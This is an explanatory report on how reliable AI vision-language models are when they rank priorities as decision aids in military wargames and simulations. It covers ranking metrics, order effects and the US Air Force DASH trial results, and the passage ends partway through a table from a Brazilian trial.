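# Multimodal AI models as decision aids in wargames and military simulations: how reliable their priority rankings are and how to test them

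## Wargames, simulations and the models that advise in them

Armed forces have begun to give their staffs AI models that take in maps, images and written reports and answer with advice. Much of this happens in wargames and computer simulations, where a bad recommendation wastes time and may embarrass someone but kills no one. The advice can take the form of a priority ranking. The staff supply a picture of the situation and a goal, and the model ranks the units, vehicles, sites or people in the picture (the *entities*) by how urgently they deserve attention. A vision-language model, which is trained on broad data, accepts images and text and replies in text, can do this. It produces its ranking very differently from older scoring software, and many of the doubts about relying on the ranking stem from that difference.

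### Wargame, simulation and live command

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and then face the consequences inside the game. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of Pentagon wargaming by the audit office of the US Congress, uses a similar definition. Some wargames involve a few people around a table for a few hours, while a Navy logistics game that GAO staff watched in May 2022 had more than 200 participants. The essential features are that people make decisions and face obstacles, such as an opposing team, a shortage of supplies or missing information. It matters little whether they move pieces across a map or click in a program.

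Somebody then has to work out what the decisions led to, which wargamers call adjudication. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a beginners' guide that is not an official NATO publication, lists the options as expert judgement, agreement among the players, help from a model or simulation, and fixed rules like those in board games.

A military simulation is a computer model of forces, terrain and events that runs forward in time, with or without human players. GAO distinguishes simulations from wargames by purpose. Analysts generally use simulations to produce numerical results and wargames to study how people make decisions. Under NATO Allied Command Transformation's stricter definition, an activity in which an automated system makes the decisions is not a wargame, and the handbook calls it computer- or simulation-assisted analysis. The distinction is less clear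 in practice, as Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling acknowledge in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations* when discussing their own prototype, in which a language model plays the attacker.

The handbook also warns that wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive. If a team follows an AI model's advice and wins, the win is weak evidence that the advice was good, because it is a single result from a game that nobody can repeat exactly. A simulation can run the same situation a thousand times, but its results are only as good as its model of the world.

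Live command differs from both. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes command and control as the function through which military authorities allocate, direct and coordinate their forces. The forces are real and there is no second run. (Military exercises sit in between, since they move actual troops and equipment without an actual enemy.)

### The jobs a model can do

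AI models now fill nearly every role in wargames. They can be players, as in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), where they acted out a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. They can also help to adjudicate, as large language models (models that work mainly with text) did in a few seminars at the US Army War College during academic year 2026, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026). Earlier games there had strict rules and slow adjudication, and running the rules tended to get in the way of learning.

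Language models can also write material for wargames. For *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), Meerveld et al. had wargaming experts compare texts written by people and by a language model for various stages of preparing and playing a game. The model's texts were as good as the human ones or better on every task where a comparison was possible. In November 2026, Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit*, written by a practitioner, described most such uses as fairly normal for people who had put the time in, though they had mostly been demonstrations a year or so earlier. These uses included having a model provide a decent though imperfect opposing side.

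The fourth job, adviser, is the one discussed from here on. An adviser is a *decision aid*, meaning that it advises a person who remains responsible for the decision. Weller and colleagues, who work in the planning office of the German armed forces, included a simple example in their prototype. A single player defends the Baltic states for ten rounds, taking up to three actions in each, and can open a chat window to ask a language model what to do next. The model can draw on documents such as a NATO assessment handbook. The player still chooses the actions, much as a commander chooses after the staff have presented the options. The results rest mainly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken, so they are a poor guide to how well a current model would advise. Language models' answers also depend partly on chance, which, as the planners point out, makes them hard to validate.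 It is still typical for the model to advise and the player to decide. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a larger version, in which a human player has a staff of AI assistants with different personas, each offering a view.

Drinkall separates three degrees of involvement: chatbots that advise, systems that suggest courses of action (proposed plans for meeting an objective) but cannot carry them out, and agents with authority to act. The first two are advisers. Their mistakes are harder to spot than an AI player's, which are visible on the map. An adviser's mistake affects the game only if a person accepts it, and by then it looks like that person's decision.

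### From the screen to a recommendation

In an invented training exercise, a brigade staff is defending half of an island, and its goal for the next six hours is to keep the road to a field hospital open. One company of engineers is free. The duty officer's map shows four things that could need their help: a cracked bridge, a halted supply convoy, a burnt-out fuel point and a leaning radio mast. The officer gives the model a screenshot of the map, a drone image of the bridge and the latest reports, then types the four names in that order and asks the model to rank them by how urgently they need the engineers.

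The software first resizes the pictures and cuts them into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. An image encoder, itself a trained network, turns the squares into lists of numbers that reflect what each square shows and what surrounds it. A further layer converts these lists into *tokens*, the units that the language part of the model processes. Some models have no separate encoder, but most designs still turn a picture into a sequence of tokens. This process can lose detail. If the symbol for "damaged" is only a few pixels wide and resizing blurs it, later steps cannot recover it.

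The question, the reports and the four names also become tokens, mostly words and pieces of words, and join the image tokens in one long sequence. Each token carries information about its position. The sequence passes through many layers, and in each one the model updates its numbers for a token by mixing in information from other tokens. How much each of those contributes depends on the tokens themselves and on billions of parameters set during training, not on a weight that someone entered for a factor such as "bridge on the hospital road".

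At the end the model gives every possible next token a score $z$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the output. Suppose only two entities could rank first, and each name is a single token. The bridge scores 2.0 and the convoy 1.8. At a temperature of 1, the bridge comes first with a probability of 55 percent and the convoy with 45 percent. At 0.2, the probabilities are 73 and 27 percent. The higher score is certain to win only as the temperature approaches zero, and even then tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what else the server is processing, may tip a near tie. So the same question about the same screen can produce different rankings. Hogan and Brennen deliberately keep this randomness so that repeated runs of a game show a range of outcomes. It is at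 best a nuisance for a staff officer who asks once and acts on the answer.

The model then adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next one. When it chooses the entity for second place, its choice for first place is already part of the input. The model therefore doesn't score the four entities separately and then sort them, although the list looks as if it did. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which often helps, but they produce that reasoning token by token too.

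In the exercise, the model ranks the bridge first, followed by the convoy, the fuel point and the mast, and gives a one-sentence explanation for each. Its explanation for placing the convoy second is that, according to one of the reports, the convoy carries blood for the hospital. The officer looks at the drone frame again, agrees about the bridge and recommends sending the engineers there, but the brigade commander makes the decision.

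The ranking is sensible, but it is also the order in which the officer typed the names. That order enters the computation through position information and through which names precede others. Labels matter because "fuel point" and "Objective Hammer" are different tokens with different associations from the training text, even if they stand for the same tanks on the same hill. A red icon in place of a grey one, or another map style, changes the numbers that the encoder produces from the image. None of this changes the facts about the road or the hospital. A well-trained model may well give the same ranking regardless, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees it, so researchers have run experiments on order effects and similar influences.

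### The conventional alternative

A rule-based scoring program handles the same problem with arithmetic that anyone on the staff can follow. Somebody decides which facts count and how many points each is worth, and the program adds up the points. For the invented exercise, the rule might give an item 3 points for being on the hospital road, 2 points for each level of damage and 1 point if the brigade needs it within six hours.

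| Entity | On the road (0 or 1) | Damage (0 to 2) | Needed within six hours (0 or 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Fuel point | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Convoy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Radio mast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The program ranks the fuel point above the convoy. An officer who disagrees can find the number responsible. If each level of damage added only 1 point, the fuel point would drop to 3 and rank below the convoy, which would stay at 4. Shuffling the rows, renaming the entities or recolouring the map doesn't change the ranking, because none of these is an input, although a carelessly written program may break ties by row order. The same inputs always give the same scores.

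The rule can still be wrong, because somebody chose its weights, perhaps badly. It also relies on a person or a separate detection program to look at the drone frame and enter a 1 for the bridge's damage. It has no column for blood supplies, so the report about the convoy's cargo, arguably the most important line on the screen, doesn't change the ranking. The vision-language model can use that line even if nobody foresaw it. But the officer can't tell from a single answer whether the model put the convoy second because of the blood or because it was second on the list. The written explanation mentions the blood, but it is also generated text and would probably read just as smoothly either way.

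The two approaches can also be combined, with a model filling in the columns from the images and reports and a fixed rule computing the scores. The staff could check each entry against the picture, though an error in an entry would still carry through to the ranking.

### Why armed forces want such advisers

Speed is the reason officials give most often. According to the U.S. Air Force's 2026 *WarMatrix* briefing slides, an older-style wargame takes 12 to 18 months to carry out, and the service's new AI-assisted wargaming system cuts development timelines for wargames and operation plans by 70 to 80 percent. The claimed reduction comes from the organisation promoting the system. The desire for faster command draws on an older idea, which Drinkall traces to the American strategist John Boyd, that the side that observes, orients itself, decides and acts faster than its opponent tends to win.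 The Air Force has also timed AI tools against human staff in trials such as DASH 3, which Henley (2026) describes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

Experts are scarce, too. Weller and colleagues report that specialists on Russia and China are hard to book because world tensions have put them in demand, and that there are never enough people who can guide players through a complicated game. Staff also work from a mix of maps, sensor images, messages and spreadsheets, and until recently no single program could take in all of these together with a question in plain language.

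Most of the public evidence about actual programmes is American. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes the unit as promising "AI-assisted planning capabilities, decision support tools, and automated workflows", first for the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes the aim as helping planners handle large amounts of operational data. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that June that Indo-Pacific Command was preparing to use the tools in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise that sets headquarters staff against a simulated enemy. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Warfighter Experiment 2025* (2025) reports that AI tools sped up the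 drafting of courses of action in a week-long digital wargame the command and its allies held in November.

WarMatrix had its first operational use in a two-week Air Force wargame that ended on March 27, 2026, with more than 150 participants. The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, describes it as a human–machine team that keeps human judgment central to planning and adjudication. Language models help with research, planning and analysis, while a physics-based simulation checks whether plans are feasible and determines the results of engagements. AI-generated courses of action are on the development roadmap. The overview slide also lists real-time operations among the system's uses, along with force design and work for students, so moving it from wargames to live command may take little further change.

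The wider push comes from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. According to *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, its January 2026 AI strategy has seven lead projects, three of which are relevant here. Ender's Foundry is for AI-enabled simulation. Agent Network is for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". GenAI.mil gives the department's personnel access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Separately, the Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office runs the Maven Smart System, which fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. Less information is public about work elsewhere. Weller and colleagues mention a German study of how language models could speed up command in the land forces, with proposed uses ranging from simple information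 retrieval to recognising the situation and recommending action.

GenAI.mil is the least specialised of these programmes, but it may matter most for priority rankings. Gemini and Grok both accept images, so an officer with access to either, on a network cleared for the material, could paste in a map and ask for a ranked list without waiting for a dedicated planning tool, even if no one had tested the model on that kind of question.

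## What makes a priority ranking good

Testing a ranked list requires some idea of what a good one looks like. That depends on the goal, because ranking entities by how badly they need help can give a different order from ranking them by how much they would benefit from it. In the island exercise, the officer asked which of four things needed the engineers most urgently. The burnt-out fuel point has the worst damage, so in one sense it needs them most. But it may be beyond saving, in which case an hour's work there does less for the hospital road than an hour at the bridge.

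Public services face the same ambiguity. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Rank?* that housing policies often tell caseworkers to put the most vulnerable people first, while caseworkers' performance measures favour helping whoever would benefit most.

### Goal, criteria and weights

Multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options on several counts at once, makes these choices explicit. Somebody states a goal, then chooses criteria and weights to suit it, as in the island's points table. In the simplest version the value of entity $i$ is a weighted sum,

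$$V(i) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(i)$$

where $s_k(i)$ is its score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. The ranking is the order of the values.

Changing the weights on the criteria can reverse a ranking even when the facts stay the same. A British government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, has a worked example with four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent, option A scores 85 and option C 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 percent, A scores 82.5 and C 83, so C moves into first place. Neither set of weights is a miscalculation, so there is no correct first-place option until someone chooses which set to use.

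The guide also warns against setting weights by importance alone. Each weight should reflect how much the gap between the best and worst options on that criterion matters. Safety matters a great deal to a family buying a car, but it should hardly affect the choice if all the cars on their list are about equally safe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* quotes Robert Nozick's view that "reasons do not come with previously assigned weights" and that deciding partly means assigning them. If Nozick is right, a model cannot always discover a commander's priorities, because some are not set until the commander decides.

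When the stated preferences don't settle a ranking, a model may fill the gap with an unstated assumption. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (both since overtaken), on questions with this kind of gap. Some questions gave a ranking of single items and required a choice between two bundles. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it held only that item and the other held twenty, and their answers rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on another type of question, but it led Claude to pick that answer even when the facts settled the question. These were abstract puzzles, but an officer who types "rank these by priority" also leaves some preferences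 unstated.

### Three sources of a reference ranking

A reference ranking is the order that an evaluator scores the model's answer against. It can come from experts, an explicit rule or simulated outcomes.

In the British guide's procedure, experts meet in a workshop to score the options, discuss outliers and record any disagreement they cannot resolve, so that analysts can later check whether it affects the result. Averaging alone would hide a split. If half a panel ranks three entities ABC and the other half ranks them CBA, all three have the same average rank, although nobody on the panel thinks they are equal. Expert labels can also be coarse. The emergency-room records that Pokharel and colleagues use contain triage nurses' ratings on a five-level urgency scale, which does not rank patients within a level. Experts with the same training may also all make the same mistake.

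A rule is easy to apply and can produce a new reference ranking whenever a fact changes. But a model that considers something the rule omits, such as the blood in the convoy, would lose marks for a sensible answer. For many years American homelessness services used a scoring questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which has since fallen out of favour. Pokharel and colleagues cite evidence of racial bias and weak predictive validity in the standard instruments of this kind. A model that matched such an instrument perfectly would also reproduce its faults.

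The third option is to simulate. An analyst runs the scenario many times for each entity, with help going to that entity first, and orders the entities by the average result. This comes closest to measuring what a commander cares about, but it depends on the simulator's model of the world, including its model of the opponent. It also doesn't directly produce a full order, because the value of helping C may depend on whether A has already been helped.

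A study can combine these sources. *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2025) used a hand-weighted rule to supply training labels and the win rate to measure success in a simulated contest between teams of ground vehicles. Its system won more than 80 percent of its games against baseline models. A win rate reflects perception, planning and the weakness of the opponents together, so it is only weak evidence about any single ranking.

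If a panel, a rule and a simulation all put the same entity first, a model that ranks another entity first is probably wrong. When the three disagree, the model's score will depend heavily on which one the evaluator scores it against.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Some requirements apply whatever the weights are. Write $R(f, g, p)$ for the ranking a model gives when the facts are $f$, the goal is $g$ and the presentation is $p$. Invariance means that

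$$R(f, g, p) = R(f, g, p')$$

whenever $p$ and $p'$ convey the same facts. If the model's answers vary by chance, the requirement is that each ranking should come up equally often under both presentations.

Before the test, an evaluator must decide which differences between inputs count as presentation and should be ignored by the model. The order of a list contains no facts if software shuffled it. But if staff routinely type the most pressing item first, the order is evidence of what they think, and using it is arguably correct. Labels can also be informative, like "field hospital", or arbitrary, like "Objective Hammer".

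A good ranking must also be sensitive to changes that matter. If the reference ranking changes because the bridge has collapsed instead of cracking, or because the goal is now to protect fuel, the model's ranking should change in the same direction. Testing only invariance or only sensitivity is risky, because a model that always returns the same list passes every invariance test, and one that reacts to everything will pass many sensitivity tests.

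### Cycles

A single list can't contain a cycle, but one can appear when a staff asks about entities two at a time and the model ranks A over B, B over C and C over A. The classic objection to such preferences is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector pays ten cents for each swap she prefers and, after three swaps, owns the stamp she started with. A brigade with engineers at A could lose hours the same way, moving them to C because the model ranks C over A, then to B because it ranks B over C, then back to A because it ranks A over B.

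Philosophers disagree about whether cyclic preferences are always irrational. Gustafsson (2022) argues against them in *Money-Pump Arguments*, while Baumann (2022) argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality rules them out only in some cases. This dispute matters less for a priority ranking with stated weights, because the weights give each entity a numerical score $V$. If $V(A) > V(B)$ and $V(B) > V(C)$, then $V(A) > V(C)$. A persistent cycle therefore shows that the model isn't applying one fixed set of weights to each entity.

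It has to be persistent, since chance can also produce cycles. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), which reconsidered more than 20 studies of supposedly intransitive people and animals, found no unambiguous evidence and demanded proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". For language models there is now fairly strong evidence. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, put repeated pairwise questions to seven open-weight models on topics ranging from city populations to moral dilemmas. If each item had one underlying score plus independent noise, then whenever $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time, the win rates would satisfy

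$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}).$$

In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this condition by more than noise could explain. Cycles remained when the researchers held wording and order fixed.

Their explanation is that a model mixes several orderings, each of them consistent. Voting theorists have known for centuries that combining consistent orderings can produce a cycle. If three voters rank ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C and a majority prefers C to A. The same can happen when criteria take the place of voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) gave each of several benchmark metrics one vote and found a cycle among three language models. Chawla and colleagues needed one ordering to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas and the equivalent of nearly five to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's. If priority rankings behave similarly,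 an officer who asks once gets one of several possible priorities without knowing that the others exist.

Cycle rates differ between models. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models judged long answers to questions, the rates were 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5, all older models by now. Pokharel and colleagues use a measure that goes back to Kendall and Smith,

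$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where $T$ is the number of cyclic triples and $T_{\max}$ the largest number possible. Five entities form ten triples, of which at most five can be cyclic, so one cycle gives a $\zeta$ of 0.8.

A model whose pairwise choices contain no cycles may still rank the same items differently tomorrow. For example, a program that picks a random order each time and answers every pair accordingly never produces a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models compare homeless households and emergency patients. A Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but a Qwen model was the most consistent from run to run on all four, despite having the most cycles on three.

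### When an extra entity changes the order

Adding an irrelevant entity shouldn't change the order of the others, but it can under some respectable scoring methods. For example, the order can change when a program scores entities on two equally weighted criteria, converts each score into a share of that criterion's total, and averages the shares.

| Entity | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Value without C | Value with C |
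|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0.525 | 0.400 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 0.475 | 0.433 |
| C | 4 | 0 | – | 0.167 |

C is worse than A on both criteria, so nobody would choose it. But adding its 4 points to the total for the first criterion reduces A's large share by more than B's small one, and B overtakes A. Decision analysts call this *rank reversal*. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace its study to Belton and Gear's work on the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method that derives weights from pairwise comparisons. One remedy is to divide each score by the best score on its criterion. A then gets 0.71 and B gets 0.67, with or without C.

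The island's points table can't suffer from this problem, because it scores each entity separately. A vision-language model can, because it doesn't.

*Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) tested published conventional methods for this problem by re-running 27 worked examples, which the methods' inventors had picked to demonstrate them. In 26 of the examples, the top option stayed first when the researchers made weaker options slightly worse. Four produced cycles when the method scored each pair alone, and in 13, combining the pairwise results did not reproduce the original ranking. Requiring a language model to produce no reversals would therefore hold it to a higher standard than many formal methods meet, although anyone can trace a formula's reversal to its cause.

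Some reversals are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. It also describes a visitor who is happy to stay for tea but leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what the other choices mean or reveals something about the host. Defenders of the independence principle reply that it was meant only for additions that bring no new information. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Preferences* express doubt that anyone can distinguish these additions from others without assuming something much like the principle itself.

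In a military scenario, if a second broken bridge is added on the same road, repairing the first no longer opens the way to the hospital, so the convoy may rightly rank above that repair. A fair test should add something unrelated to the goal, such as a radio mast on another island, and a reversal should count as a fault only if no new fact explains it.

### Measuring the difference between two rankings

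The usual measure of agreement between rankings is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of entities and check whether both rankings put them in the same order (a concordant pair) or in opposite orders (a discordant pair). For $n$ entities,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Suppose a model answers ABCDE, then BACED when the presentation changes. Only two of the ten pairs, A–B and D–E, have switched, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The engineers now go to B instead of A, even though 0.6 sounds like decent agreement.

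Two simpler measures are whether the entity in first place has changed and how many of the top few entities the two rankings share. The table compares ABCDE with three possible second answers.

| Second answer | Discordant pairs | Tau | First place | Shared top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACED | 2 | 0.6 | Changed | 2 of 2 |
| ABEDC | 3 | 0.4 | Same | 2 of 2 |
| ACBDE | 1 | 0.8 | Same | 1 of 2 |

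Suppose the correct order is ABCDE. A brigade with one company of engineers to send would wrongly send it to B if it followed BACED. If it had two companies to send at once, BACED would correctly send them to A and B, but ACBDE would send one to C instead of B, even though ACBDE has the highest Kendall's tau of the three rankings. ABEDC has the lowest tau but gives the correct assignment in both cases. The right measure therefore depends on how many entities the staff can act on.

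The *flip rate* is the share of test items on which the answer changes at least once across equivalent versions. It means little unless the evaluator reports what counted as a change (the full order or just first place) and how many versions were tested. If each new version has an independent 5 percent chance of changing first place, ten versions give a flip rate of about 40 percent. Answers can also change by chance when the input stays the same. With the bridge and the convoy as close as they were at a temperature of 1, two runs on the same input would disagree about first place roughly half the time. Evaluators should therefore report the flip rate alongside a control that measures how often answers change when the same input is repeated.

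### Stability and correctness

A good ranking must stay stable when only the presentation changes, because the reference ranking depends on the facts and the goal, which stay the same. If two answers put a pair in opposite orders, one of them must be wrong unless the reference ranks the pair as tied. For example, ABCDE and BACED disagree on two pairs (A and B, D and E), so without ties they contain at least two errors in total. An evaluator can know this without having a reference ranking, which makes invariance tests easy to run.

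Consistency tests can't show that a ranking is right. Suppose the reference ranking is ABCDE, and a model ranks entities only by visible damage, which gives DECBA. It gives this ranking on every run, whatever order the entities are presented in and however they are labeled. Its flip rate is zero, its tau with itself is 1, it has no cycles, and adding a sixth entity never reorders the first five. But its tau with the reference is −0.8. It also passes some sensitivity tests, because its ranking responds to changes in damage. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures also can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

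Making a model's rankings more stable can make them less accurate. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, had Llama 3.3 70B rank books and films for users, and compared its ranking of each list with its ranking of the same list reversed. For lists of 30 books, asking for one item at a time instead of a full ranking raised the average tau between the two rankings from 0.47 to 0.65, but the share of users' actual favourites that reached the top five fell from 0.53 to 0.44. With films, both figures improved, so a test of stability alone would have missed the loss of accuracy with books.

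Some instability does no harm. Swapping A and B loses one point if A is worth 80 and B 79, but 40 points if B is worth 40. Tau and the flip rate treat these two swaps alike, so it helps to record the loss in value as well. Mazurek and Calvo give an example from NASA, where astronauts compared features of a planned lunar station in pairs and analysts coded "more important" as 2. When six of the features are ranked, coding it as 6 instead makes a room table and trash removal swap third and fourth place. Their weights under the original coding were 0.1615 and 0.1632, and another standard method gives them equal weight, so the swap probably matters little to the station.

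A near-tie is harmless only if the entities really are close under the agreed weights, and checking this requires a reference that gives each entity a value as well as a position. The direction of the flips also matters. If the entity listed first in the prompt always wins the near-ties, the person typing the list is deciding them, probably without realising it. It is better for the model to report a near-tie as one, but a prompt that asks for a strict order from first to last doesn't allow this.

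## Trials with military staff and reports from war

The most encouraging evidence for AI advisers comes from trials that compared them with serving military staff. Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of these trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one narrow part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Battle managers then try the tools in a simulated battle in Las Vegas.

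### The DASH sprints

DASH 1 came closest to testing the judgement that a priority ranking needs. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes the task as working out which actions towards an entity are possible, permissible and desirable, from an attack to a rescue or a delivery of supplies. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the entities could be friendly, hostile, neutral or unidentified units, or events and relationships. Four companies and an Air Force team wrote the software. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software.

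In DASH 2, that July, six companies and an Air Force team had to match weapons to targets. *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a DefenseScoop article by a reporter who watched part of the event, describes software that ranked the available weapons for a battle manager, often with reasons. British staff joined for DASH 3 in September, when the tools had to propose courses of action for problems such as rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged or protecting a Navy ship adrift without power.

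| Sprint | Task | Staff alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Choose actions towards an entity | Baseline | Staff with tools decided seven times faster |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes | Tools produced 10 in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | Propose courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48 percent viable | Tools took under a minute; the best reached 97 percent viable |

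The DASH 1 result is for people using the tools, as a staff would use a decision aid. Henley also reports three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors comparable to human ones. But the battle managers did the unaided scenario first, so some of the gain may come from practice or from an easier second scenario. Starting half the crews with the tools would have helped to separate these effects.

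The speed figures for DASH 2 differ. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the times in the table, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from them that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the sprints, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came sixteen times faster. Perhaps his figure includes the time a person took to read and choose among the options, which would make it the more useful measurement, but nobody has published an explanation.

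Some of the fast plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example of a tool that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A tired officer could easily miss that kind of mistake. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people and that one correction to one tool would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Claude blamed the two-week schedule for the errors, which is plausible.

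Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of each 300 would be invalid. No battle manager can read 300 options in a few minutes, so the staff depend on the order in which the software lists them. Ohlund said that the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. The published accounts give scores for the validity of the options but not for their order.

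It is also unclear how well staff can check the options. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey argues for keeping AI to narrow uses, where experienced people have a fair idea of what the answer should look like. Yet the DASH 2 tools appealed to Air Force staff partly because they proposed ships, satellites and cyber operations that the staff wouldn't have thought of. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, so he is least able to check the suggestions that add most to what he knows.

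### What 97 percent and 48 percent measure

Henley reports that in DASH 3 the best tool scored 97 percent for "viability and tactical validity", while people scored 48 percent. Ohlund himself qualified this result in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress, giving them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of how well weapons and jammers worked, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them.

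The software was also new to the scenario, but the company behind the 97 percent tool had cleaned up the briefing data beforehand, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written passages into a form the tool could use. The comparison is therefore between a program with well-prepared data and hurried people unfamiliar with the scenario. It still has some value, since staff in a war would also be hurried, but somebody would have to prepare the data there too, probably while it was changing.

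The comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance. Several tools took part, and the Air Force hasn't published the others' scores. Even if all the tools were equally good, one would score highest by chance, and its score would overstate how good the tools are. A fairer test would compare the average tool with the average crew, or pick the best tool in one set of scenarios and measure it in another.

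The DASH 3 simulation also did not fully include weather, even though DASH 2's best-known mistake was about cloud. Organisers instead announced effects such as airfield closures manually. The 97 percent figure may therefore be weak evidence of whether the developers had fixed that kind of error.

Viability scores don't measure whether a tool ranks plans in the right order. A plan is viable if it could work, so a tool could get a perfect score and still put the worst of ten viable plans first. In the island exercise, for example, sending the engineers to the radio mast is viable but doesn't meet the hospital's needs.

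It is also unclear how far the results apply to vision-language models. The Air Force kept the companies anonymous, and the published accounts don't identify the models or describe any tool interpreting a photograph or a map. Breaking Defense describes the DASH 1 tools as "agentic AI". In DASH 3, Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) but remained wary of language models with no training in military jargon, which suggests that some of the tools used language models. Thousands of weapon pairings in an hour, however, look more like the work of a conventional program trying out combinations.

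The scoring is also unclear. Henley mentions an assessment team in DASH 1, and researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance and workload in DASH 2. But the accounts omit who judged whether a plan was viable, what criteria they used, and whether they knew which plans came from a machine. If they knew, their opinion of AI could have raised or lowered the scores.

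No published account of the sprints describes anyone giving a tool the same problem twice, either unchanged or with the entities reordered or renamed. The second scenario in DASH 1 was deliberately different from the first. The sprints therefore provide no evidence on invariance, and even a tool that scored 97 percent could have changed its first choice whenever the entities were reordered.

In a later sprint, a Space Force officer led the crew, and software assessed each trial in real time. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no speed or validity figures for the sprint, but quotes Ohlund as wanting future problems to be ambiguous, with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they make it much harder to choose a reference ranking.

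### A doctrine test in Brazil

A smaller trial for the Brazilian Air Force has a more open account of its software. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant that runs without an internet connection, because analysts can't send classified images to a commercial service. It searches a military manual for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and newer ones now outperform them.

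Four experienced image analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas, with the manual open. The assistant took the same test.

| Test taker | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26.0 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42.0 |
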